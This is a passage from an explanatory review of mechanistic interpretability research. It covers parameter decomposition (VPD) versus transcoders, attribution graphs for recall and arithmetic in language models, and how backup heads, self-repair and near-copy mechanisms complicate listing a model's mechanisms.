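| Only those with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The loss falls very slowly in the last stages of training, so a small gap in loss can represent a large share of the run. The 0.01 gap between the first two rows corresponds to almost a fifth of the run.

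The row that keeps only subcomponents with an importance above zero is the most relevant for explaining a single output. Its loss of 2.94 means that the typical probability of the correct token falls from about 6.7% to 5.3%. The roughly 200 subcomponents named in an explanation perform like the model did 12% of the way through its training. If networks learn rare skills last, as Michaud and colleagues propose, such explanations may leave out many of those skills.

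Bushnaq and colleagues know of only one other result to compare with VPD's figures, in which researchers recovered 10% of the compute after replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million entries. VPD's figures cover every layer of a far smaller model, and the comparison assumes that both models used their training compute about as efficiently.

### The comparison with transcoders

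Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on the same model and replaced all four MLP layers with them. VPD increased the loss less than the transcoders did for a given number of active pieces. This held whether the researchers counted pieces per matrix, pieces per layer or total parameters in use.

However, VPD was trained on the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to imitate each layer separately. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, the best ones did better than VPD, but only when they received the same kind of input as in training. That input was either the original model's activations or activations that already contained errors from the transcoders in earlier layers. The table shows the increase in loss for transcoders that each cover one layer.

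| Method | Tested on original activations | Tested on activations with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

A perfect copy of each layer would do equally well in both tests. The transcoders' failures suggest that they had partly learned to correct for one another's errors, not just to copy the original layers. This supports using VPD to study mechanisms, even though transcoders can be better for reproducing the model's outputs under fixed conditions.

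An automated test measured how easy the subcomponents were to interpret. A language model saw several passages on which a subcomponent was important and one on which it was not, and had to find the odd one out. VPD scored about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer, and better than those trained on the final output. It scored this well only when the researchers ignored importances below 0.1, which they consider fair because dropping subcomponents with such low importance barely changes the loss.

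### Does the number of parts settle?

If the number of subcomponents depended on the model and not on the researchers' choices, it would be a much better candidate for a count of mechanisms than the size of a dictionary.

The rule that excludes the lookup table also discourages splitting a general subcomponent into specialised ones. Suppose VPD replaced one general subcomponent with ten specialised ones, each for a different kind of text. On any token, nine of the ten would count as unneeded, so the masks could switch them back on. The combined output would then be too large and point in the wrong direction.

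Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of available subcomponents, from about 19,000 to 156,000. They counted a subcomponent as in use if it was active at least once per million tokens. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, with similar accuracy and a similar number active per token. In the transcoders, by contrast, the number of entries in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

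This is the strongest evidence so far that a model might have a definite number of parts, but the number still depends on the cut-off. The run with the original capacity is the main decomposition, which has 9,972 subcomponents in use when judged by average importance. The same decomposition therefore gives two totals, one at least 40% higher than the other.

A stable total also doesn't mean that each run finds the same parts. The researchers looked for entries in a small decomposition that had several close matches in a larger one, which would be a sign of splitting. Among the transcoders, 57% of the entries in a dictionary of about 4,000 had more than one close match in a dictionary of about 32,000. Between the smallest and largest VPD runs, the figure was only 2.7%. But VPD's subcomponents generally did not closely resemble those of other runs, so few could have had several matches whether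 or not splitting occurred.

Then there is the question of which subcomponents belong together. A mechanism may need several, and Bushnaq and colleagues propose grouping them by description length. Each time the network uses a group, it costs

log₂(k) + α × (number of subcomponents in the group)

where k is the number of groups. The first term is the cost of naming the group, and the second is the cost of writing out its contents. Merging two subcomponents saves a name whenever the network needs both, but adds unnecessary contents whenever it needs only one.

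The balance depends on α, which the researchers choose. Suppose two subcomponents in a list of 10,000 are important equally often. If each is needed in half the cases where the other is, merging them shortens the description only when α is below about 6.6. If the overlap is 90%, the limit is about 60. A higher α leaves more, smaller mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully and rarely used the groups, since they could usually interpret single subcomponents. Their results suggest that the number of subcomponents may settle, but don't yet show how many mechanisms there are.

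### How much robustness is enough?

VPD's main weakness is that its decomposition does not fully meet the rule it is trained to follow. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for damaging masks on fresh text and measured the KL divergence between the masked model's predicted probabilities and the original's, which is zero when the two match and rises as they differ more.

| Search steps | Divergence from the original model |
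|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 20 steps, the model could still produce text that was not complete nonsense. By 160 steps, it was much worse than a model that gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability, which would have a divergence of at most 10.8. This happened even though the masks removed nothing that VPD had marked as fully important.

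Complete robustness to removing unused mechanisms may be too strict a requirement. In superposition, unused mechanisms still add a little noise, which is harmless because it mostly cancels out. Suppose 10,000 unused mechanisms each add +1 or −1 at random. Their total will usually be within a few hundred of zero, but removing all the ones that add −1 raises it to about 5,000. Most people would still describe those mechanisms as unused, yet the decomposition would fail a strict test.

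Bushnaq and colleagues suggest the more practical standard that the decomposition should hold up under the removals people actually want to make. For example, someone might remove the subcomponents a model uses for biology so that it loses that knowledge. This choice is very unlikely to line up with the noise on an unrelated text, and if it did, the damage would probably be limited to that text. The test is therefore whether one choice of masks causes trouble on many inputs.

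The figures in the table already partly account for this, because the search had to use the same settings for all 128 passages in a batch and couldn't tailor them to a single passage. That makes the failures harder to dismiss as noise, although the search could still have exploited peculiarities of that batch. A better test would be to find damaging masks on one batch and apply them to another. If they still did damage, the decomposition would have a systematic fault.

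The right standard also depends on what the list is for. Researchers can check the effect of removing ten subcomponents by running the model without them, but if they explain an output by naming 205 subcomponents, they are also claiming that thousands of others did not matter, and they can't test every combination of those. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for explanations of single outputs to be combined into an account of the whole model. They expect better search methods could make it substantially more robust.

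### Tests on larger models

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), who have a competing method, report the most direct outside test in *Weights Read and Write Features*. They trained VPD on a single weight matrix from each of GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B. On the same kind of odd-one-out test, where random guessing gives 20%, VPD scored 37% on GPT-2 small but only 20% and 22% on the two larger models. Ignoring low importances, which had helped in the original study, still left the scores on the larger models close to chance.

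They also tried using the subcomponents to make targeted changes. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each matrix's output, chose one of its features, and removed the subcomponents that seemed to influence it most. They measured how precisely this affected the chosen feature and compared the result with removing random subcomponents. VPD's selections did no better than random ones in any of the three models. The competing method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), did 2.7 to 6.7 times better than random. On the odd-one-out test, ASPD scored 57% to 68%.

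Cao and colleagues think VPD performs poorly because it learns only from the model's final output, which is a poor guide to a matrix many layers earlier. ASPD compares its reconstruction with the output of the matrix itself. Adding this comparison to VPD raised its odd-one-out scores slightly, to 43%, 25% and 24%.

These results give reason for caution about scaling VPD up, but they don't overturn the results on the smaller model. Bushnaq and colleagues say that several of VPD's settings usually need extensive tuning for each new model, and a competing team has less reason to tune them well. Cao and colleagues also decomposed one matrix at a time, while the original study decomposed all 24 together. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats how well parameter decomposition scales and how to interpret its parts as open questions.

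ASPD scores better, but it does not require the parts to add up to the original weights or the unneeded ones to be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues left out these conditions because they found that they had mixed or harmful effects on their measures. Without them, the training does not rule out a lookup table. ASPD's parts are easier to recognise and edit, but they are not necessarily the network's own mechanisms. Researchers also choose the number of parts. When Cao and colleagues applied ASPD to all of GPT-2 small, they allotted 6,144 parts to each of its 72 matrices, or 442,368 in total.

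## How do mechanisms combine to produce one output?

To explain an output, we need to know how the mechanisms active on the input work together, as well as which ones they are. In the simplest case, each mechanism raises or lowers the scores of possible next tokens, and the model adds up these changes. Researchers have found this pattern in factual recall and arithmetic. But mechanisms can also feed into, block or multiply one another. An explanation that names only a few mechanisms can reproduce the right answer while missing most of the ones that matter.

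### Adding up partial answers

A language model ends its calculation by giving every token a score, called a logit, and converting the scores into probabilities. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 2.7. The logits depend almost linearly on the residual stream, which is a sum, so researchers can calculate how much each attention head or MLP directly adds to each token's logit.

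*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) lists the mechanisms that a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters uses to complete prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads attend to the subject and raise the scores of facts about the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others attend to "country of" and raise the scores of many countries, without favouring the right one. Mixed heads do both, and the MLPs raise the scores of countries in general. "Italy" gets the highest score because it is both a country and a fact about the Colosseum.

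Suppose the subject heads add 3 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome", the relation heads add 3 to those of "Italy" and "Spain", and there are no other candidates. With the subject heads alone, "Italy" and "Rome" each have a probability of 49%. With both groups, "Italy" has a probability of 91%.

Chughtai and colleagues call a computation additive if several components independently raise the correct answer's logit, have different effects on other tokens, and together favour the correct answer, even if none of them would rank it first alone. In their toy example, a network tests whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the logit for "true" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is a multiple of 3, and the logit for "false" is always 1.5. "True" exceeds 1.5 only when both circuits contribute, so the network answers correctly although neither circuit tests for divisibility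 by 6.

The heads seem to work separately. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raises the score of "basketball", even though the prompt asks for a country. This makes mechanisms easier to list, because we can describe what the head does without knowing the question. However, the dataset was small and handwritten, and preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

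### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that a model subtracts by combining many rough rules rather than using a single exact algorithm. When Llama 3 8B completes "226 − 68 =", one neuron is active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logit of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each adds a little to the logit of 158, and together they add enough for the model to output it.

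About 200 neurons in each of the model's later layers, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough to get the arithmetic right. Of these neurons, 91% matched recognisable types of rule. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. Accuracy didn't fall to zero, partly because several other rules usually supported the same answer.

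Nikankin and colleagues also examined why the model gets some sums wrong. They found that, on average, more of the neurons applied to problems it got wrong than to those it got right, but they added slightly less to the correct answer's logit. So to tell whether the model will succeed, we need to know how strongly each mechanism acts as well as how many are active.

These results make it harder to say what counts as one mechanism. Subtraction could be listed as one mechanism, a few dozen types of rule, or 3,200 neurons. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, the rules built up gradually over training. The quanta hypothesis would predict a sudden change if subtraction were one quantum, so it fits this gradual build-up better if each rule is its own quantum.

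### Building an attribution graph

A component can also affect the output indirectly, through later components. An attribution graph is a diagram of these influences for one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues built theirs from the features of a cross-layer transcoder, which stands in for the model's MLPs. The graph starts from the tokens of the prompt and ends at the likely outputs, with the active features and the transcoder's errors in between. An arrow from one feature to another has the strength

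source activation × connection weight

A feature with an activation of 4 and a connection weight of 0.5 adds 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the next feature's input. Because the researchers hold the model's attention patterns fixed, the contributions to a feature add up exactly to its total input.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph. They ignore the signs of the arrows' weights and rescale the weights entering each node to add up to 1. A path's strength is the product of the weights along it. For example, if one feature supplies half of a second feature's input, and the second supplies 40% of the output's input, that path has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. The researchers keep the most influential nodes and then the most influential arrows between them.

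The table shows four versions of the graph for a prompt where the model completes an acronym. Completeness is roughly the share of the important inputs that come from nodes still in the graph rather than from errors or pruned nodes.

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness falls steadily as the graph shrinks, so these figures don't show a natural size for the explanation. Researchers then simplify the graph further by grouping similar features by hand.

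### Recall and addition in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to make "Austin" a more likely output. To test this, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step, although the graph also showed a shortcut directly from Dallas to "Austin".

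Ameisen and colleagues found parallel routes when the same model added 36 and 59. One route estimated the size of the answer, while the other worked out its last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 supported answers ending in 5, and other features supported answers near 92. Together they favoured 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 but kept the original tens digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the final 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91, so this account is only approximate.

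The model needs an intermediate layer of features that combine last digits, each with its own threshold, because a single feature can't detect a sum in one step. A feature's input is one contribution from the first number plus one from the second, and the feature is active when that input exceeds its threshold. Suppose a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The problems 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same numbers in the same positions, so their two inputs add up to the same total as the first pair's. At least one of them must therefore exceed the threshold too, so the feature can't respond only to sums of 5.

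Explaining a network by listing its mechanisms depends on the same mechanisms being reused in different contexts. The last-digit feature, for example, also works outside arithmetic problems. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995 by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

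These examples are selected successes, and the graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Almost every prompt involved several routes in parallel. Outside researchers can now make similar graphs for public models with tools that Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe.

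Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on a task that researchers already partly understood. GPT-2 Small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Earlier work had found neurons that make years after the starting year more likely and years before it less likely. The paper found relevant transcoder features, but they behaved differently from those neurons. The most influential feature for the answer "18" favoured large numbers whatever the starting year, so it could support "62" even when the war began in 1790. Another worked only for starting years from about 06 to 14 and favoured endings from 10 to 30. Several features like these could together pick later years even if none of them compares two years.

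### "The princess lost her crown"

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues made attribution graphs from VPD's subcomponents, which are pieces of the model's own weights. These graphs include the attention layers, and the researchers could test how much a short graph leaves out. The strength of an arrow from subcomponent c′ to subcomponent c is

attr(c′ → c) = (∂a_c / ∂a_c′)* × a_c′ × g_c′

Here a_c′ and a_c are the activations of the source and the target, meaning how strongly each responds to its input. The derivative is how fast the target's activation changes when the source's changes slightly. The asterisk means that the calculation blocks any route through other subcomponents, leaving only the direct effect. The last term, g_c′, is the source's causal importance. The formula therefore estimates how much the source directly contributes to the target on this prompt. For example, a derivative of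 0.5, a source activation of 4 and an importance of 1 give an attribution of 2. An importance of 0 makes the attribution 0, which excludes sources the model could do without.

The main example is "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the small model that the researchers decomposed gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the subcomponents behind this prediction, they recalculated the importance scores, keeping as few subcomponents as possible while still predicting "her". The easier of two versions removes all the other subcomponents completely. The stricter one also requires the model to still predict "her" when an adversarial search turns the others partly or fully back on in the most damaging combination it can find.

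The easier version leaves six subcomponents, which form two paths:

1. Two MLP subcomponents in the first layer respond to "princess". Two attention subcomponents in the last layer then carry the information that she is female to the position of "lost", where it raises "her".
2. Two MLP subcomponents in the third layer respond to the verb "lost" and raise pronouns that could follow it.

This explanation is simple, and the six subcomponents predict "her" more confidently than the whole model does. They also predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". But they fail the stricter test completely, as the table of probabilities for "her" shows.

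| Subcomponents protected | All others removed | Others varied at random | Others varied to do most damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents describe the main paths. They correspond almost exactly to the strongest paths in the 150-part graph, and removing the last subcomponent of the first path from the full model changes its top prediction to "his". But they don't explain why the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 rather than 0.895, because they leave out the full model's paths that support other words and the subcomponents that suppress those paths.

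A short explanation can therefore list enough mechanisms to produce an answer but leave out others that the model used. Removing everything outside the chosen parts is close to the sufficiency test that Barez and colleagues recommend, and the six subcomponents pass it easily. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that much earlier research on circuits probably has the same problem, because it relied on similar tests.

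Some of the damage may come from harmless noise in unused parts. But the larger graph kept a probability of 0.443 under the same kind of search, which suggests that many of its extra subcomponents matter. That is still below 0.586, and the searches ran for only four steps. The researchers did not try to interpret all 150 subcomponents.

A matching prompt, "The prince lost his crown", gives some evidence that different prompts use some of the same subcomponents. Its stricter graph has 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the 150 in the princess graph at the same positions, but it lacks the path that carries femaleness. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with only the six main subcomponents from the prince prompt, the model predicted "his". The model may therefore default to male pronouns unless another mechanism overrides them.

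### Closing a bracket

The second example is the prompt "< u , v", after which the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. The easier method finds 14 subcomponents and the stricter one finds 158. Most of the 158 seem to deal with brackets and other closing marks, so even this simple task uses a noticeable part of a list of about 10,000.

This case also shows that the easier test can mislead researchers about a whole step of the computation. Removing the relevant attention outputs in the second layer of the full model lowers the probability of ">" to 0.015, so they clearly matter. But when Bushnaq and colleagues removed them from the 158-part graph and ran the easier test, which switches off everything outside the graph, the probability stayed at about 1. Under the stricter adversarial search, it fell to 0.021, close to the full model's result.

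The attention layers work partly in sequence. The second layer brings forward information about the open bracket, which helps trigger the third layer's search for an opening mark. Adding up separate contributions to the output would miss this dependence.

Later in the network, the effects do add up. Two MLP subcomponents contribute most to ">". Removing only the first lowers the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.158, which divides the odds by 6.4. Removing only the second lowers it to 0.243, which divides the odds by 3.8. Adding to a logit multiplies the odds, so if the two effects are additive, removing both should divide the odds by about 24 and leave a probability of 0.048, close to the measured 0.046.

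### Where addition fails

This arithmetic can fail when one mechanism suppresses another. In conversations, the features that lead Claude 3.5 Haiku to say it can't answer are active by default, but a familiar name suppresses them. When Lindsey and colleagues asked which sport the unknown "Michael Batkin" plays, the model declined to answer. When they activated its features for known names and answers, it named a sport, apparently at random.

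Suppression subtracts from a feature's input, but once the feature reaches zero, further suppression has no effect. Suppose a feature receives a default input of 3, and two other features each subtract 5. Removing either one leaves an input of −2, so the feature stays off. Removing both turns it on, so testing one mechanism at a time would miss their effect.

A mechanism's effect can depend on the context. Given "(4 + 5) * 3", the features that add 4 and 5 directly make the wrong answer "9" more likely. They also activate features that use 9 as an intermediate result and make "27" more likely, but only when other features indicate that there is more to calculate. An entry for the addition features would have to describe both effects and the condition for the second.

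Attention is harder to treat as a sum because it multiplies signals. How strongly one token attends to another depends on the product of a query from the first and a key from the second. If the query is 2 and the key is 3, the score is 6. Setting either to zero makes the score zero, so the 6 can't be divided into a part from the query and a part from the key. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a query subcomponent active on some verbs such as "is" and a key subcomponent for "it" together detect phrases such as "it is", which neither can detect alone.

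Ameisen and colleagues avoid these products by holding attention fixed, so their graphs can miss the main step. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which year the Second World War ended, with three choices, and it correctly chose B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature active on the text after "(B)", but it did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

Attention can also saturate, when a head already gives one token nearly all of its attention and a slightly stronger signal changes almost nothing. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and a signal puts one ahead by a score of 10. That token gets 99.995% of the attention. The local sensitivity is only about 0.000045, so multiplying it by the signal of 10 gives an estimated contribution of 0.00045. But removing the signal cuts the token's share to 50%, a drop more than 1,000 times as large as the estimate.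 VPD's formula uses this kind of local sensitivity, and Bushnaq and colleagues warn that it can underestimate the effect of removing a part.

### From influences to a computation

An attribution graph records how strongly parts of a model influenced one another on a single prompt. It doesn't give the rule that turns their inputs into an output, so nobody can run the graph without the original model. Bushnaq and colleagues contrast it with a computational graph, which would contain those rules and work as an algorithm on its own. They regard their explanations as incomplete because they have only the attribution graph.

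To predict what a model will do on a new input, we need to know the rule that combines its parts' activations, and an attribution graph may not identify that rule. Suppose two parts have activations x = 2 and y = 3, and a third part has an activation of 6. The third part might compute x × y or 3x + 2y − 6. At these values, both rules give 6 and have the same sensitivities, 3 to x and 2 to y, so they produce identical attribution graphs. If x and y double, the first rule gives 24 and the second gives 18.

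Bushnaq and colleagues have begun studying how subcomponents interact inside MLP neurons. Early results suggest that the interactions are simpler than they could have been, perhaps because the subcomponents have to be removable in any combination, which wouldn't be possible if many of them all affected one another. The researchers say this evidence is far from definitive.

Ameisen and colleagues tried to find connections between transcoder features that hold for every prompt. They found many strong connections between features that are never active together, which therefore never affect what the model does. The connections were much easier to interpret when they considered only features active in two-digit addition. Features for digit pairs such as 6 and 9, or 7 and 8, connected to features for numbers ending in 5, and most of the other connections made sense too. They could see this because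 they could run all 10,000 addition problems and record when each feature was active. They had made numerous mistakes when labelling the same features from ordinary text, and most of what a language model does has no complete set of problems to check against.

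## What if a model holds many copies of the same mechanism?

If two parts of a network do the same job, ablating one hardly changes the output, so researchers can miss the mechanism. Language models often contain parts with overlapping jobs, so a list of mechanisms may include the same one several times or omit it.

Parts that look like copies can be related in different ways:

- Exact duplicates do the same thing on the same inputs.
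- A backup does little while another part is working and takes over when that part fails.
- Near-copies do similar jobs in different contexts.
- Several parts can each carry a share of one computation. They look alike, but none of them can replace the others.

### Two parts that can each do the job

Suppose parts A and B each supply 4 units of evidence for an answer, and evidence beyond 4 units has no effect on the output.

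| Parts left in place | Evidence | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 | 4 |
| A only | 4 | 4 |
| B only | 4 | 4 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

If parts A and B can each produce a behaviour alone, a researcher who removes one part at a time finds no mechanism, although removing both destroys the behaviour. Someone who looks for the smallest set of parts that reproduces the output finds two equally good explanations, {A} and {B}. We could count this as one mechanism, because A and B perform the same function, or as two, because they are in different places in the model.

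Without saturation, the output would be 8, and removing either part would halve it. Both parts would then belong in the explanation, and we could find them by removing one at a time.

VPD requires unneeded parts to be removable in any combination, so it can't mark both A and B as unneeded. But the rule gives no reason to keep A rather than B. It would even allow VPD to give each part an importance of 0.5, because two parts at half strength still supply 4 units.

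Testing every combination of parts would settle the matter but would take too long. A list of 10,000 parts has about 50 million pairs and 170 billion triples. At 1,000 tests per second, a single input would take 14 hours for the pairs and more than five years for the triples.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

The best-known backups are in GPT-2 Small, which completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced such predictions to a circuit of attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, and others use that signal to steer attention away from "John". Three "name mover" heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

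Most types of head in this circuit come in several copies. Two heads detect the repetition by attending from the second "John" to the first. Two induction heads attend to the token just after the first "John", which an earlier head has marked as following that name. Both pairs pass the position of the first "John" to later heads, so they do the same job in different ways. Induction heads normally help to predict that a repeated token will be followed by the same token as before, but here later heads use their output to locate a name.

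To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues removed all three at once by replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing unrelated names. The gap between the logits of "Mary" and "John" shrank by only 5%, because other heads now copied the right name. The researchers picked the eight heads with the most influence after the removal and called them backup name movers.

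These eight spares behaved in different ways before the removal. Four acted much like name movers, two copied both names equally, one paid more attention to the first "John", and the last seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the removal and found a somewhat larger effect. The logit gap fell by about 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, which lowers the odds of "Mary" over "John" from 13 to 1 to 10 to 1. The backups' direct contribution to the gap rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backups at their original outputs, so they couldn't respond to the loss, the gap shrank by a further 0.57. The backups' response therefore accounts for some of the model's resilience.

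### Self-repair in larger models

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it doesn't rely too much on any of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, which ruled dropout out as the general explanation. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. When they replaced an attention layer's output, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads.

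Some late MLPs also responded to the ablation by lowering the score of the model's preferred token less than they normally do. When the ablated attention layer was in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

The MLPs change because the output they were partly cancelling is gone, not because they act as a backup. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) explains this with a simple case. Suppose one part adds 1 to a token's logit and a later part responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. If we remove the first part, the later one no longer subtracts anything, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. Another part seems to have taken over 70% of the job, although nothing else in the model can do it.

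Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair in ordinary text by removing single attention heads. They measured it as the amount a head directly adds to the correct token's logit minus the amount the logit falls when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many later heads across several families of models, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

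Part of this repair comes from the model's final normalisation step rather than from another mechanism. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head tends to make the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains is scaled up. Suppose a token has a logit of 15, of which the head supplies 0.5, and removing the head scales up the rest by 2%. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect could account for about 30% of self-repair, though they warn that the figure is rough.

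They also found that GPT-2 Small's backup name movers move names in other kinds of text. "Backup" therefore describes their role in one task, and listing it as their function would be misleading. Induction heads did not seem to be repaired in this way, although the researchers call that evidence anecdotal.

A model may not have a backup circuit for every concept. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for backups of the circuits that four models use for animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things. The researchers removed each model's circuit, ran the same search on what was left, and found almost nothing that could do the job. This is good evidence against a compact backup, but the paper notes that the search could have missed one spread over many connections.

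### When a group matters but no single head does

Removing a group of heads can change an answer that removing any single head would not, even when the heads are not copies. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies models that process both images and text, in cases where an image conflicts with what the model learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing 21 heads together flipped some of the answers. In 85.5% of those cases, removing any one head alone did not flip the answer. The figure was 35.3% in PaliGemma 3B, where one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

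The percentages that the paper treats as a measure of redundancy could also arise if the heads' contributions simply add up. Suppose an answer leads by 3 logits and 21 heads each contribute 0.5 to that lead, so none of them is redundant. Removing one head leaves a lead of 2.5 and the answer stays the same, but removing all 21 puts it 7.5 logits behind.

Researchers can tell this apart from the case of A and B by measuring logits as well as answers. Removing A leaves the output unchanged, but removing one of 21 contributing heads reduces the lead. In the image experiments, removing single heads reduced the lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, which suggests that the heads together produced at least part of the lead.

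### Spare parts or standing opposition?

Gong and colleagues describe backups as parts that stay inactive until the main ones fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most apparent backups already counteract the main part in the intact model. Removing the main part weakens this counteracting effect, much as in Rushing and Nanda's example of a part that subtracts 0.7.

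Deleting a part can't distinguish these explanations, because it shows only what happens with and without the part. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal's strength instead. They gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements that differed in one fact, and asked whether each statement was true or false. In each model, one or two neurons supplied just over half of the difference between the two answers. The researchers set these core neurons to various levels between their values on the true and false statements, then measured how much other parts contributed to the right answer.

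A dormant spare should do nothing until the signal falls below some level, and then switch on. An opposing part should respond steadily all the way along. For most parts, the results were close to a straight line:

E = own + γλ

Here E is the part's contribution to the right answer, and λ is the strength of the core signal, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal favours neither answer, and −1 when the signal is reversed. The slope γ is negative for parts that oppose the core. For example, a part with own = 1 and γ = −3 lowers the right answer's lead by 2 in the intact model and raises it by 1 once the core signal is neutral. Someone who deleted the core would see the part's contribution change from negative to positive and might mistake the part for a backup.

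Of the 81 parts tested downstream of the core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the core. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the results at two strengths in between, with a typical error of 9% of the part's range. In GPT-2 Small's name-copying circuit, seven of the ten heads that the method could test followed the same rule, and all seven opposed the main heads.

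This is strong evidence that many apparent backups respond gradually, but it may not apply to all of them. The researchers tested the larger models on only one task, and they selected parts whose outputs were linked to words such as "true" and "false". Under the rule, a part can also have a negative slope and still help in the intact model if its own contribution is large enough. The backup name movers may be like this, since Gong and colleagues found that the backups together contributed 0.57 before the main heads were removed.

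The two explanations lead to different lists. A dormant spare would be a second entry with the same function as the first. An opposing part would need its own entry because its function is to hold back the main mechanism. In that case, the model might have no second copy of the main mechanism.

### Near-copies and false specialists

Mechanisms can also seem to specialise when they don't. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for separate circuits for common and rare tokens in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" the model should predict "D". They sorted tokens into four bands by frequency and added a mixed set. For each model and set, they ran an automatic search three times, each time removing the connections that seemed to matter least until only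 a small circuit remained. This produced 75 circuits.

The circuits were less specialised than they looked. Those for rare tokens were larger, and each band's circuit had connections that the others lacked, but these connections also helped when the circuit was tested on other bands. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

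In the example of A and B, two connections can each do the job, so the search can remove either one. A small difference between common and rare tokens may determine which one it removes. The result looks like two specialised mechanisms, although both connections work for both kinds of token.

Makou and colleagues also checked that their method could find real specialisation. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. Ablation confirmed that six of these networks used different components for each rule, and the method detected the difference. The method could still have missed specialisation inside a single component, or an advantage smaller than one to three percentage points of accuracy in the Pythia models.

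Bushnaq and colleagues found a more convincing pair of near-copies with VPD. One query subcomponent works with a key for "it" to detect phrases such as "it is". The same query subcomponent also works with a second key, which responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". The model therefore has a second detector, mainly for "there is", that overlaps with the first.

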